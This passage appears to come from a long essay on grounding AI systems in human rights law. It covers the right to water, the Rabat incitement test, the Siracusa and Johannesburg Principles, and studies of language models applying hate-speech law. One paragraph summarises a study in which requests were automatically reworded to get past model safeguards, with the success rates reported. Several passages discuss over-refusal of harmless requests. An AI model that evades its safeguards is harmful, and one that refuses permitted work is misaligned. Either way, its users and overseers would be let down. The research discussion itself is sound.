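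The experiment compared feedback on past failures and showed that a rights-based list can change what a model criticises. Because it did not train an agent on the feedback, it could not test whether doing so would improve the agent's behaviour.

### Text, rulings and conflicts between rights

The suture case shows a clear difference between the two proposals. A court would be unlikely to find that an assistant violates anyone's rights by recommending a patent application, so Bajgar and Horenovsky's system would probably allow the advice. The Google approach is more useful here because it also covers positive rights and harms that fall short of a violation. But it requires a model to work out what a general article means in each case, the difficulty that Bajgar and Horenovsky tried to avoid by naming a judge.

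*UDHRBench* (2026), a test of language models based on the Declaration, shows how an interpretation can go unnoticed. Two models supported detaining someone, and the benchmark marked them as misaligned on the grounds that Article 9 "explicitly prohibits" detention for anticipated conduct. Article 9 prohibits "arbitrary arrest, detention or exile" but does not mention anticipated conduct. The European Convention allows detention, under certain conditions, when it is reasonably necessary to prevent an offence. The benchmark's answer may be defensible, but it is its designers' interpretation of Article 9.

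Vazquez Llorente and colleagues write that no single international document can resolve every clash between rights, and that legal cultures will rank the rights differently. They want "conflict-resolution rules" that stop an agent from balancing rights alone and refer it to jurisprudence or to frameworks suited to the context. Their approach therefore needs rulings on the conflicts that the Declaration does not settle, and someone still has to decide whose rulings to use.

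### Cases as training material

Kolt and colleagues note that the original constitution for Claude, the document of principles Anthropic used to train its assistant, included principles based on the Declaration, while the revised version does not. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed a newer idea, which was to supplement such principles with a collection of precedents. According to Caputo, the researchers began with questions from an online legal advice forum and asked experts which details mattered, such as a user's age. A language model then produced variations for members of the public to judge.

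Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared long lists of safety rules with a brief principle and some illustrative cases as guidance for models. They attacked the models with an automated method that rewords a harmful request to get past safeguards. Against LLaMA-3-8B, a small 2024 model, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with no extra instructions, 78% with the long rules added to the prompt, and 72% with the cases added. Training lowered the success rate to 38% when the model learned to reason from rules and to 30% when it learned to reason from cases. The case-trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the rule-trained one.

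This is encouraging for using cases to guide AI, but the "precedents" were examples of how an assistant should handle a request, not court rulings. A European Court judgment concerns what a government did to someone. Before an assistant could learn from it in the same way, somebody would have to rewrite it as a case about an assistant and decide which parts of the court's reasoning still applied.

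## The right to water: what a general comment adds to a treaty

A general comment is easier than a court judgment to turn into guidance for an assistant, because it explains what a right requires of every state that joined the treaty.

Water is a hard test of how much a general comment can add to a treaty, because the ICESCR does not mention it. Article 11 recognises a right to an adequate standard of living, "including adequate food, clothing and housing". In November 2002 the ICESCR's treaty body, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted *General Comment No. 15 (2002), The right to water* (2003), which interprets those words as including a right to water and sets out its content in eighteen pages.

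### From "including" to a right

The Committee takes the word "including" in Article 11 to mean that food, clothing and housing are only examples. On this reading, the article also covers other guarantees that are essential to an adequate standard of living. Water is essential because nobody survives without it, so Article 11 protects it.

As further support, the Committee cites its 1995 comment on older people, which had already called water a right. It also cites Article 12 of the covenant, which protects health, and health depends on clean water. Two other UN treaties mention water expressly, one in a provision on women's living conditions and the other in a provision requiring states to combat disease among children.

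The word "including" shows that the list is open, but the case for adding water depends mostly on the Committee's test of what is essential. That test could admit a good deal besides water, such as heating in a Norwegian winter. Water has a stronger claim than most candidates because people cannot make proper use of the food and housing on the list without it.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2026 opinion on strikes, holding that a treaty's silence excludes a subject only when the text, context and purpose all support excluding it. It also relied on the word "including" in the rules on treaty interpretation to show that judges may consult materials those rules do not list.

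### What the Committee specified

General Comment No. 15 divides the right into three elements. *Availability* means a sufficient and continuous supply for drinking, washing, cooking and hygiene. *Quality* means water free from germs, chemicals and radiation that threaten health, with an acceptable colour, smell and taste. *Accessibility* means that water is within safe physical reach, affordable and provided without discrimination, and that people can obtain information about it.

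States may achieve much of the covenant gradually, as their resources allow. But the Committee also lists core obligations that apply immediately, and a state cannot excuse a failure to meet them. They include providing the minimum amount of safe water needed to prevent disease, distributing water facilities fairly, protecting people's safety when they fetch water, and adopting a national water strategy.

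Parts of the general comment are definite enough to apply without a court. A well that makes people ill fails the quality requirement however much water it yields, and a clean tap fails the accessibility requirement if women risk assault on the way to it. Other parts replace one vague word with several that are narrower but still imprecise. The tap must be at a "reasonable distance" and waiting times must not be "prohibitive", but the Committee sets no limit in metres or minutes.

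The general comment says that the quantity of water should correspond to World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, and that some people need more because of their health, climate or work. It does not set a number of litres, and it warns against judging adequacy "by mere reference to volumetric quantities and technologies". It also says that each state should set national benchmarks, discuss them with the Committee, and report on them five years later.

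### Litres, metres, minutes and money

The only figure in litres in the comment is in a footnote on how many people in 2000 lacked a supply that could provide 20 litres a day. The Committee did not make that figure a standard. For quantities, it cites work by Bartram and Howard for the WHO and a 1996 article by the water researcher Peter Gleick, who proposed 50 litres per person per day for drinking, sanitation, washing and cooking.

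In a 2003 study published by the WHO, Howard and Bartram estimated that people who fetch water from up to 1,000 metres away, or spend up to 30 minutes on the round trip, seldom collect more than about 20 litres each per day. A tap on the plot raises the figure to about 50 litres, and several taps indoors raise it to 100 or more. Howard and Bartram used 1,000 metres and 30 minutes as the upper bounds of a level of service that still left serious health concerns, but people now quote them as limits that the right imposes.

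The UN human rights office used a range of 50 to 100 litres in a 2010 fact sheet. The UN Development Programme suggested in 2006 that a household should not have to spend more than 3% of its income on water.

None of these figures is binding. Gleick's is a scientist's proposal, the WHO's are technical guidance, the fact sheet only explains the law, and the 3% is a policy target. The Committee's comment refers to WHO guidelines, which gives the litre figures somewhat more standing than the 3%, but the comment is not binding either.

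The Human Rights Council created a post for an independent expert on water in 2008. Thais and colleagues, who piloted their benchmark for language models on the right to water, cite the Council's resolution as their example of a mandate to clarify legal norms. The expert's reports, like those of other rapporteurs, are advisory, and they do not always include a number. Léo Heller, who later held the post as special rapporteur, argued in 2015 against a single worldwide percentage for affordability because costs and circumstances vary too much. An assistant can therefore tell a user that UN guidance recommends at least 50 litres a day, but it would be wrong to say that international law guarantees that amount.

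### Three courts and a prepaid meter

South African judges had to decide whether to turn a figure like this into law. Their constitution does mention water, giving everyone a right of access to "sufficient water" and requiring the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve this progressively. A 2001 national regulation set the minimum at 25 litres per person per day or 6,000 litres per household per month, within 200 metres of the home.

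Johannesburg gave each account holder 6,000 litres of free water a month. In Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, it replaced an unmetered flat-rate supply with a choice between a restricted yard tap and a prepaid meter. Once the free allowance ran out, the meter shut off the water until the resident bought credit or a new month began. Lindiwe Mazibuko, whose plot housed twenty people, refused a meter in March 2004 and had no water supply until she applied for a meter in October. She and four other residents sued.

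In 2008 the High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres of free water per person per day, treating the amount in the national regulation as a minimum that a court could raise. In March 2009 the Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to 42 litres, which it considered enough for a dignified life. It required the city to supply that amount free to residents who could not pay, as far as was reasonable given the city's resources.

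The Constitutional Court of South Africa set aside both orders that October in *Lindiwe Mazibuko vs City of Johannesburg* (2009) and declined to fix any amount, partly because the constitution entitles people to reasonable government measures and does not let them claim a quantity of water immediately. The Court also thought the choice belonged to elected governments rather than judges, because governments were better placed to study social conditions and budgets and voters should be able to hold them responsible for their targets. It also feared that a fixed number would be too rigid. The experts in the case had given many different amounts for the same suburb, even though everyone knew how its households got their water and what they used it for.

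In earlier cases on housing and HIV treatment, the Court had refused for the same reasons to adopt the UN Committee's idea of a minimum core that every state must provide, and it kept to that position.

The Court declined to set a number, asked instead whether the city's policy was reasonable, and found that it was. In an average Johannesburg household of 3.2 people, the free allowance came to about 60 litres per person per day. But the average plot in Phiri held 8.8 people, who got about 23 litres each, and the twenty people on Mazibuko's plot got 10. The Court acknowledged this unevenness, but accepted that the city could not keep count of who lived on each plot and that a larger allowance for everyone would mostly benefit small households. It also gave the city credit for adding 4,000 litres a month for registered poor households, though even that would have left the people on Mazibuko's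 plot with less than 17 litres each per day. The Court noted that a policy the city had never revised might not have been reasonable.

The judges in this case were applying South Africa's constitution, and the country did not ratify the ICESCR until 2015, so their ruling does not refute the Committee's interpretation of the covenant. They agreed with the Committee that access to water is a right but disagreed about who should turn "sufficient" into litres. Their ruling left the minister's 25 litres as the binding national minimum. A developer may therefore find the most exact answer to a rights question in a government regulation rather than in a text from a human rights body.

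### How much weight the committees carry

The International Court of Justice (2010) adopted its "great weight" formula in a case about Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. It reasoned that states had set up the Human Rights Committee specifically to supervise the ICCPR, and that international law should be clear and consistent so that individuals and states would know their rights and obligations. The Committee's interpretation supported the one the Court had reached itself, so the Court could give it great weight without changing its own.

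In *Application of the CERD* (2021), the International Court of Justice disagreed with the committee that monitors the convention against racial discrimination. Qatar complained that the United Arab Emirates had expelled Qataris and banned them from entering. The convention prohibits distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin", and the Court had to decide whether this covers a person's current nationality. The committee thought it could. In a 2004 general recommendation (the committee's term for a general comment), it had written that treating people differently because of their citizenship is discrimination unless the treatment serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it.

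The Court began with the text, reasoning that people have their origin from birth, while nationality is a legal status that can change. The convention also expressly lets states distinguish between citizens and non-citizens, and most states do so in their laws. The drafting history supported the same reading. The Court turned to the committee's position only after that. It said it had "carefully considered" the position, but it referred back to its own reasons and did not explain where the committee had gone wrong. The UAE won by eleven votes to six, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

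It is hard to tell from these cases how much "great weight" matters, because a committee's view did not clearly change the Court's answer in any of the three. The Court agreed with the committee in Diallo's case and rejected its reading in Qatar's. In the 2026 strike opinion, the Court used the labour bodies' pronouncements to confirm a conclusion it had already drawn from the treaty. A developer can take a general comment as good evidence of what a treaty means, but should also check how well the text supports it. General Comment No. 15 is fairly well supported, because Article 11 has an open list and no clause that excludes water.

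### Law without consent

Governments that lose an argument to a committee often complain that they never agreed to its interpretation. The UAE argued that the racial discrimination committee's opinions were neither the practice nor the agreement of the states that had joined the convention. It added that the committee had justified its position mainly by citing its own "constant practice" instead of following the rules on interpreting treaties. According to CEBRI's *O direito de greve*, employers' representatives at the ILO made a related objection about strikes, arguing that the expert committee had no authority to interpret conventions because the ILO's constitution reserves that power for the International Court of Justice.

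The objection has some force in the case of water. Reiners, in *General Comment No. 15 on the Right to Water (2002)*, writes that the comment surprised everyone involved, because general comments usually interpret rights that are already in a treaty. The ICESCR also did not create the committee that wrote the comment. The UN's Economic and Social Council created it in 1985, nine years after the covenant took effect.

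Defenders can reply that states agreed to an open list when they accepted the word "including", and that somebody has to decide what belongs on it. They can also defend the Committee by pointing out that a general comment is not binding, so it cannot impose law on a state. But a developer who relies on that second defence can no longer present the comment as law that states must obey.

The better reply is that many states later agreed. In 2010 the UN General Assembly recognised a right to safe drinking water by 122 votes to none, with 41 abstentions, and the Human Rights Council then affirmed that it derives from the right to an adequate standard of living. These votes support the right itself more than the details the Committee set out. They also were not unanimous, which matters because of the strike opinion. There, a significant majority of states accepted the labour bodies' interpretation,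 but the International Court of Justice held that it could not find an agreement among the parties because a number of states opposed it.

### A notice on the door

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that a private company will cut off her water on Friday over an unpaid bill. She has lost her job and has two small children.

Under General Comment No. 15, before anyone, including a private supplier, interferes with a person's water, the authorities must ensure that the person gets reasonable notice, full information, a genuine chance to be consulted, and access to legal remedies and legal help. If the reason is an unpaid bill, the person's ability to pay must be taken into account, and "under no circumstances" may anyone lose the minimum essential level of water.

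The assistant could use the comment to ask whether the company gave notice, whether it knows she has lost her job, whether it will leave a reduced supply running, and whether she can appeal before Friday. It could also help her write a letter citing the comment, provided the letter describes it as a UN committee's interpretation.

The assistant could not learn from the comment how many litres the company must leave her, or whether a local judge would consider the letter. It would need to know the law where she lives. In South Africa, the Water Services Act requires reasonable notice and a chance to object, with some exceptions, and forbids a supplier to deny basic water to someone who proves that she cannot pay. The Act would help her more than the comment because the company has to obey the Act.

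Her position would be different if she had one of Phiri's prepaid meters. The Supreme Court of Appeal thought a meter that shuts off after the free allowance unlawfully discontinues the supply. The Constitutional Court of South Africa called the shut-off a temporary suspension, to which the Act's rules on notice do not apply, and thought a duty to warn residents every time their credit ran low would be close to absurd. The UN Committee condemns "arbitrary or unjustified disconnection" but does not mention prepaid meters. An assistant relying only on the general comment might tell a resident of Phiri that the city owed her a warning, although the country's highest court on constitutional matters had already decided that it did not.

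## Incitement to hatred: the six-part Rabat test

Most human rights law on speech limits what governments may ban, but Article 20(2) of the ICCPR requires them to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". An AI assistant that helps people write speeches, posts and leaflets will sometimes get requests close to this line, and it needs a way to tell which ones cross it.

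The article defines none of its main terms, so if a politician calls for a minority's shops to be closed, a court has to decide whether that is advocacy of hatred or an ugly policy proposal. "Hostility" could mean a feeling or an act. The article also doesn't specify whether the speaker has to want the result, how likely the result has to be, or whether the state should respond with prison, a fine or a right for victims to sue.

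### How experts wrote the Rabat Plan

To try to fill these gaps, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) held expert workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011, and a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012, where the experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. About 45 experts took part in all. Those at Rabat included three special rapporteurs, a member of the UN committee on racial discrimination and a representative of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. Governments could send observers, but the experts agreed on the text. It appears in English as an appendix to OHCHR's *Informe anual de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013).

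The Plan is an expert restatement, a non-binding set of principles that specialists draft to explain existing law. The Johannesburg Principles on national security and free expression are another example.

The Rabat test does not fit well with the idea that official bodies have already spent decades deciding what rights texts mean. The experts found that case law on incitement was "scarce and ad hoc", and that governments often left real incitement unpunished while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. Their test was therefore largely a proposal for how courts should decide future cases.

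The Plan cites the definitions in the Camden Principles, which ARTICLE 19 published in 2009. "Hatred" and "hostility" both mean "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group. "Advocacy" requires an intention to promote hatred publicly. "Incitement" means statements about a group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members.

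These definitions narrow the article a good deal, but giving hatred and hostility the same meaning conflicts with one part of the six-part test. That part requires a risk of "actual action", but if hostility is only an emotion, a speaker could commit incitement by making an audience detest a group, even if nobody was likely to act.

### The six factors

The Plan offers the test for deciding when expression is serious enough to be a crime. A court would consider:

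- *Context*: the social and political situation when the speaker made the statement and people spread it. An insult that passes unnoticed in one town may be dangerous in another where a mob attacked the same group last month.
- *Speaker*: the person's or organisation's standing with the audience.
- *Intent*: whether the speaker meant to turn an audience against a group. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, so a journalist who broadcasts an extremist's words in order to expose him would not qualify.
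- *Content and form*: how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, and the arguments in it.
- *Extent*: how public the speech was, how many people it reached, how often the speaker repeated it, and whether the audience had the means to act. A single leaflet counts for less than a national broadcast.
- *Likelihood, including imminence*: whether there was a "reasonable probability" that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group. Nobody has to have acted on it, but the link between speech and harm should be fairly direct.

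A ban must also pass the ordinary three-part test for limits on expression.

The Plan distinguishes between criminal speech, speech that might justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. It treats criminal punishment as a last resort. The six factors set only the threshold for criminal speech, so they don't show where civil liability should begin.

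The leaflet mocking a preacher's teachings is at most uncivil. The experts wanted states to repeal their blasphemy laws, and wrote that freedom of religion does not include a right to a religion free from ridicule. Most requests for offensive text are probably also merely uncivil. For such speech, the Plan recommends education, public debate and condemnation by political and religious leaders. That is sensible advice for a society, but it gives an assistant little help in deciding whether to write the text.

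### All six, or a balance?

The Plan lists six factors without explaining how to combine them. Later UN guidance is stricter. Under a one-page version of the test on the Faith4Rights site (2022), a statement is a crime only if it meets all six parts. The UN's instructions to its field staff, which the Carter Center quotes, also require all six.

Requiring all six factors is less exact than it sounds, because it is hard to see what it means for a statement to "fulfil" context. Someone first has to decide how tense a situation must be, or how large an audience. The choice between requiring every factor and weighing them together can also change the result. Suppose a man with no public standing tells four friends to burn down a particular family's house tonight. If every factor has to be present, his words might not meet the test, because his status is low and his audience is tiny. If a court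 weighs the factors, the directness and urgency of his words could make up for both.

Other bodies tend to weigh such factors together. The UN committee on racial discrimination adopted a similar list in its General recommendation No. 35 (2013) and told states to take the factors into account. The European Court of Human Rights included the Rabat Plan among the international standards in its 2018 judgment in favour of three members of the Russian band Pussy Riot. But the court has its own approach to hateful speech, which it summarised in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). In that case it considered the political background, the wording and the capacity to cause harm, and explained that the outcomes of its earlier cases had depended on how such factors interacted.

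The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech*, which presents its author's own views, adds detail by dividing each factor into smaller questions and ranking the possible answers by severity. For the speaker's status, the order from least to most severe is ordinary citizen, political figure, public figure or influencer, educator, and public servant. A candidate at a rally therefore ranks below a well-known vlogger. One reason is that politicians are supposed to voice their supporters' views, while public servants have to treat everyone equally. But someone concerned mostly with the risk of a riot might well rank the candidate higher. The toolkit also concedes that intent "can be extremely hard to determine" and that the size of the audience reached is very hard to estimate.

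### Donald Trump's suspension

The best-known use of the factors was by the Oversight Board, which is not a court but an independent body that reviews Facebook's content decisions. On 6 January 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video on Facebook and Instagram that repeated his false claim of a stolen election. In it he told the rioters to go home and added, "We love you. You're very special." In a later written post he called them "great patriots". Facebook removed both posts and blocked him, first for 24 hours and then indefinitely. In *Former President Trump's suspension*, decided in May 2021, the Board considered each factor in turn.

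| Factor | What the Board found |
| --- | --- |
| Context | High tension over an unfounded claim of election fraud, with violence under way |
| Speaker | A sitting president, whose office gave his words credibility and might lead followers to think they could act with impunity |
| Intent | Unresolved, though he "likely knew or should have known" that the posts risked legitimising violence |
| Content and form | Praise for the rioters and the stolen-election claim, alongside calls to go home peacefully |
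| Extent | At least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, plus wide media coverage |
| Likelihood | A clear and immediate risk to life and to the counting of electoral votes |

The Board concluded that the violation was severe and that Facebook had been right to restrict the accounts. Under the strict version of the test, which requires all six factors, the unresolved question of intent would have decided the case in Trump's favour. "Should have known" describes negligence, which the Rabat Plan expressly rules out as a basis for criminal incitement.

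The Board could do without intent because it was reviewing a suspension, not a prison sentence. It also used the factors for a different purpose. Trump had broken Facebook's rule against praising violent events, and the factors helped the Board judge how dangerous his posts were and whether the restriction was proportionate. The posts did not attack a national, racial or religious group, so Article 20(2) did not obviously cover them. A minority of the Board wanted to consider earlier posts too, including ones about the "China virus", which would have brought the case closer to that article.

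The factors were less useful for setting the penalty. The Board rejected the indefinite suspension because Facebook had no published rule for imposing or lifting one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Access Now's *Facebook Oversight Board* (2021) records that Facebook chose a two-year suspension, after which it would check whether the risk had receded.

The decision suggests that a company can use the Rabat factors without adopting the Rabat threshold. This helps a developer who wants a checklist, but someone then has to set a new threshold, which would not have the UN's authority behind it.

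### A speech for a rally

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to write a speech for a candidate's rally a week before a local election. The user wants the speech to blame the town's Roma families for a rise in burglaries and end by telling residents to make them leave.

The assistant knows the content better than any judge would, because it would be writing it. It could also change the content by dropping the claim about an ethnic group and writing about policing instead, whereas a court has to judge a speech as the speaker gave it.

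The assistant knows less about the context. The user has mentioned the election, and the assistant will have learned in training that Roma face hostility in much of Europe. But unless the user names the town and the assistant can search the news, it has to guess whether anyone has recently attacked these families. *Hate speech severity assessment*, a version of the test from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), warns that assessors need a deep understanding of local language, culture and politics, and that speech that is low-risk in a stable democracy can be extremely risky amid corruption and political violence. People who assess speech professionally also struggle when they lack the facts. In a 2026 submission to the Oversight Board, the digital rights group SMEX objected that the Board had announced a case without describing the posts or naming the country.

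The speaker is whoever will stand in front of the crowd, presumably the candidate. The user could be the candidate, a volunteer, or a student doing an exercise. The assistant has no standing with the audience, so it is closer to a speechwriter. The Plan's speaker factor doesn't cover speechwriters, though national law on helping someone commit a crime might.

The assistant may have better evidence of intent than a court. Judges usually have to infer a speaker's purpose from the speech and past behaviour, whereas here the user has stated part of it. Even so, "make them leave" could mean voting for an eviction order or frightening the families until they go. The assistant can ask which the user means, but the user may lie.

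The extent of the speech is a guess, since the candidate might address fifty people in a hall or end up in a clip that half the country watches. The likelihood of harm is even harder to judge because it depends on the audience, the speaker and the local situation at a rally that hasn't happened yet.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case, so missing facts help the accused. An assistant that resolved every unknown in the user's favour would write almost anything, because it could rarely show that a future speech was likely to cause violence, while one that assumed the worst would refuse much harmless work. The Plan has no rule for missing facts because criminal courts already have one. The developer therefore has to choose a rule for the assistant, and that choice will often determine whether it writes the speech.

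The argument for caution is good in this case. The assistant could decline to write anything that blames an ethnic group or tells residents to make the families leave, and offer a speech about burglary instead. The candidate would lose some drafting help but could still say whatever the law allows. But this is a judgement about which kinds of help are worth the risk, and it doesn't follow from the six factors.

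### The same speech in a novel

Now suppose the user wants the speech for a character in a novel about a town that turns on its Roma families. The wording could be identical, but most of the factors change. The speaker is the novel's author, who is addressing readers. The crowd is fictional, so it cannot attack anyone. The intent may well be to show how such speeches work, and the form is artistic expression, which the Council of Europe toolkit lists among the more protected forms. The factors are useful here because a developer who relied on the wording alone would have to treat the two requests alike.

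The weakness is that the assistant knows about the novel only from the user. The toolkit warns evaluators to check whether speech is of a protected kind or only disguised as one, and a user can copy a character's speech into a real candidate's notes in seconds. The user's account would be more believable if it came with earlier chapters and an invented town, and less believable if the speech mentioned a real town and next week's date. The assistant could also write the speech as part of a scene, with interruptions from the crowd and a listener's thoughts. That would probably suit the novel better, and it would be less useful at a rally.

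### How consistently people and models apply similar laws

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people or language models agree when they apply the six Rabat factors. The closest evidence concerns section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups and other sections of the population if the incitement is likely to disturb the public peace.

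Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, had German prosecutors and laypeople judge 156 invented posts. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts scored 0.79, laypeople who had only the text of the law 0.31, and laypeople who answered a series of simpler questions 0.48.

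So trained lawyers can apply a vague law on hatred fairly consistently. But the invented posts had no real author, audience or aftermath, so the prosecutors were mostly judging words. The result is weak evidence of whether they would agree on a speaker's influence or the chance of violence.

Zufall and colleagues then built a larger collection of 1,000 posts, this time using the European Union's definition of incitement. Two laypeople labelled all of them and a lawyer labelled 101. Kappa for whether a post was punishable ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, depending on which two labellers were compared. People can apparently recognise incitement to violence much more reliably than incitement to an emotion such as hatred, since kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 for inciting violence but only from 0.00 to 0.39 for inciting hatred.

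The collection also shows that offensive speech is rarely criminal. Fewer than 1% of 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting were punishable.

Language models have had trouble with that distinction. Ludwig and colleagues tested four models from 2024, which are far weaker than current ones, and the highest agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.41. One model, Command R+, seems to have made little use of the law. Its answers agreed more with the experts' when the researchers asked about section 1000 of the criminal code, which does not exist, than when they asked about section 130.

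von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested six newer models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, on 868 of the posts. With a one-line instruction, the models caught at least 89% of the illegal posts, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were illegal. A long prompt explaining each element of the offence did not reliably help. Von Cossel suggests that the models were confusing offensive speech with illegal speech.

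Results did improve when von Cossel divided the offence into yes-or-no questions, had the model answer each one separately, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. For the three most balanced models, 80% to 86% of the posts they flagged were illegal, and they caught 82% to 89% of the illegal posts. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they exclude the 132 posts on which the lay annotators disagreed. On 102 posts that an expert had labelled, the best model's flags were right 62% of the time, though only nine of the 102 were illegal.

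The same method made GPT-5 mini miss 86% of the illegal posts in the larger test. A post counted as illegal only if every required element was present, so one mistaken "no" cleared it. A developer who turned the Rabat factors into six questions that all needed a "yes" would run the same risk. An assistant that wrongly expected a small audience at the candidate's rally would clear the speech, regardless of the other five factors.

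## The Siracusa, Johannesburg and Yogyakarta Principles

Before the Rabat experts, others had written rules for courts without any power to make them binding. Three of these older restatements, the Siracusa, Johannesburg and Yogyakarta Principles, are well known. Lawyers cite them so often alongside treaties and committee comments that it is easy to forget that states never agreed to them.

### Why experts restate the law

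Article 19 of the ICCPR lets governments restrict expression when "necessary" to protect "national security", but defines neither term. In *The Johannesburg Principles*, a review for the organisation ARTICLE 19, Mendel (2003) complains that the permitted aims are so broad that practically any law fits one of them, and that international courts have done little to clarify "necessary". Judges also tend to defer to governments on security, because governments hold the evidence and can keep it secret.

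Mendel gives the example of a man named Leander, whom Sweden dismissed from a government job as a security risk. In 1987 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the dismissal without direct evidence that he posed a threat. Ten years later Sweden admitted that it had never had grounds to call him a risk, and paid him 400,000 crowns. A more exact rule might have made the court ask for evidence.

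Experts can write such rules faster than diplomats can, because they don't have to negotiate with governments.

### Siracusa: limits and emergencies

In the spring of 1984, thirty-one international lawyers met in Siracusa, Italy. The International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers, co-sponsored the meeting. According to the Commission's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1984), the organisers worried that governments were declaring martial law or emergencies as a pretext for denying rights.

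The experts went through the ICCPR's exceptions phrase by phrase.

| Words in the ICCPR | What the Siracusa Principles add |
| --- | --- |
| "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation" | The danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not count. |
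| "national security" | There must be force, or a threat of force, against the nation's existence, territory or political independence. Local unrest does not count. |
| "public health" | The threat must be serious, and the measures must specifically aim to prevent disease or injury or to care for the sick. |
| "necessary" | There must be a pressing public or social need, and the state must use the least restrictive means that will work. |
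| "public order" | This means the rules that keep society functioning, or the principles on which it rests. |

Some of these definitions exclude real cases. A government could not suspend rights because of a debt crisis, or cite national security against a riot in one town. But the definition of public order excludes almost nothing, since nearly every law helps society to function. The Siracusa Principles also set a time limit that the treaty lacks. Even in an emergency, the authorities may not keep a detainee from all contact with family, friends and lawyers for longer than "a few days, e.g., three to seven days".

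A Dutch diplomat sent the text to the UN, whose library lists it as part of the *Note verbale dated 84/08/24 from the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands* (1984), a diplomatic letter. The letter gave the Principles a UN document number, but its circulation does not mean that governments accept them. The University of Minnesota's online human rights library now catalogues them as the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles* (1985). A language model trained on pages like that could easily attribute them to the UN.

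### Siracusa during the pandemic

When governments restricted movement and gatherings to slow COVID-19, scholars used the Siracusa Principles as a checklist. *Ethical and human rights considerations in public health* (2020) applied them to Uganda's response. *Human Rights and Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) called them "authoritative guidance" in the same sentence as the UN Human Rights Committee's general comments. *The Public Health Response to COVID-19 in Vietnam* (2022) treated compliance with them as the test of whether a measure violates human rights.

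Suppose a government imposes a night curfew during an epidemic. Under the Principles, it would have to show that the curfew targets the disease and not, for example, opposition rallies, and that a milder measure such as closing bars would not work as well. The government could not suspend rights by declaring an emergency if ordinary public health limits were enough. An assistant could usefully apply these tests to almost any curfew.

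The Siracusa Principles do not always give clear answers. Their emergency rules prohibit government measures taken "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". This suits epidemics poorly, because early action often works best, and at that stage the danger is still partly a forecast. The Vietnam study also notes that the Principles accept more than one model of a democratic society, and infers that a practice could violate rights in one country but not in another.

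### Johannesburg: speech and national security

ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Applied Legal Studies at the University of the Witwatersrand brought 36 experts together in South Africa, where they adopted the Johannesburg Principles on 1 October 1995. Britain's Foreign Office helped fund the meeting. The participants included a member of the UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court's deputy registrar, but all took part in a personal capacity.

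The ICCPR allows limits on expression "for the protection of national security". Under Principle 6 of ARTICLE 19's *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996), a government may punish expression as a threat to national security only if it can prove that the speaker intended to incite imminent violence, that the speech was likely to do so, and that there was a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the violence or its likelihood. Principle 7 adds that nobody may be punished for insulting the nation, its symbols or its officials unless the insult meets a similar standard.

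Mendel supports Principle 6 with rulings from India, South Africa and the United States. In the closest match, from 1969, the US Supreme Court protected even advocacy of force unless it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to succeed. Few countries protect speech as strongly as the United States, so this is a demanding rule to propose for the whole world. Mendel quotes a later commentary by Sandra Coliver, who helped draft the Principles, in which she conceded that "Principle 6 is not yet an accepted norm of international law."

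Abid Hussain, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, endorsed the Johannesburg Principles and in 1996 recommended that the UN Commission on Human Rights do the same. The Commission, whose members were governments, noted them in its yearly resolutions on free expression. ARTICLE 19 lists both responses under the heading "Endorsements", but a government commits itself to very little by noting a text.

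Court citations need the same care, because a court can cite the Principles without following them. In the House of Lords case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), Britain wanted to deport a Pakistani minister of religion whom it accused of supporting terrorism in the Indian subcontinent. His lawyer relied on the Johannesburg Principles' definition of national security, which requires a threat of force against the country itself. Lord Slynn quoted the definition in full and then held that the danger to Britain need not be "direct or immediate". Mendel correctly lists the case among those in which courts have referred to the Principles, but anyone counting citations would mistake it for support. The case was about deportation, however, so the judges did not have to consider Principle 6.

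Part of Principle 6 has since gained authority, because the UN Human Rights Committee's General comment No. 34 requires a direct and immediate connection in nearly the same words. The Committee did not adopt the requirement that the speaker intend imminent violence.

### Yogyakarta: sexual orientation and gender identity

In November 2006, 29 experts from 25 countries met at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. The International Commission of Jurists and the International Service for Human Rights had organised the project for a coalition of human rights groups. Michael O'Flaherty, then a member of the UN Human Rights Committee, was the meeting's rapporteur and did much of the drafting.

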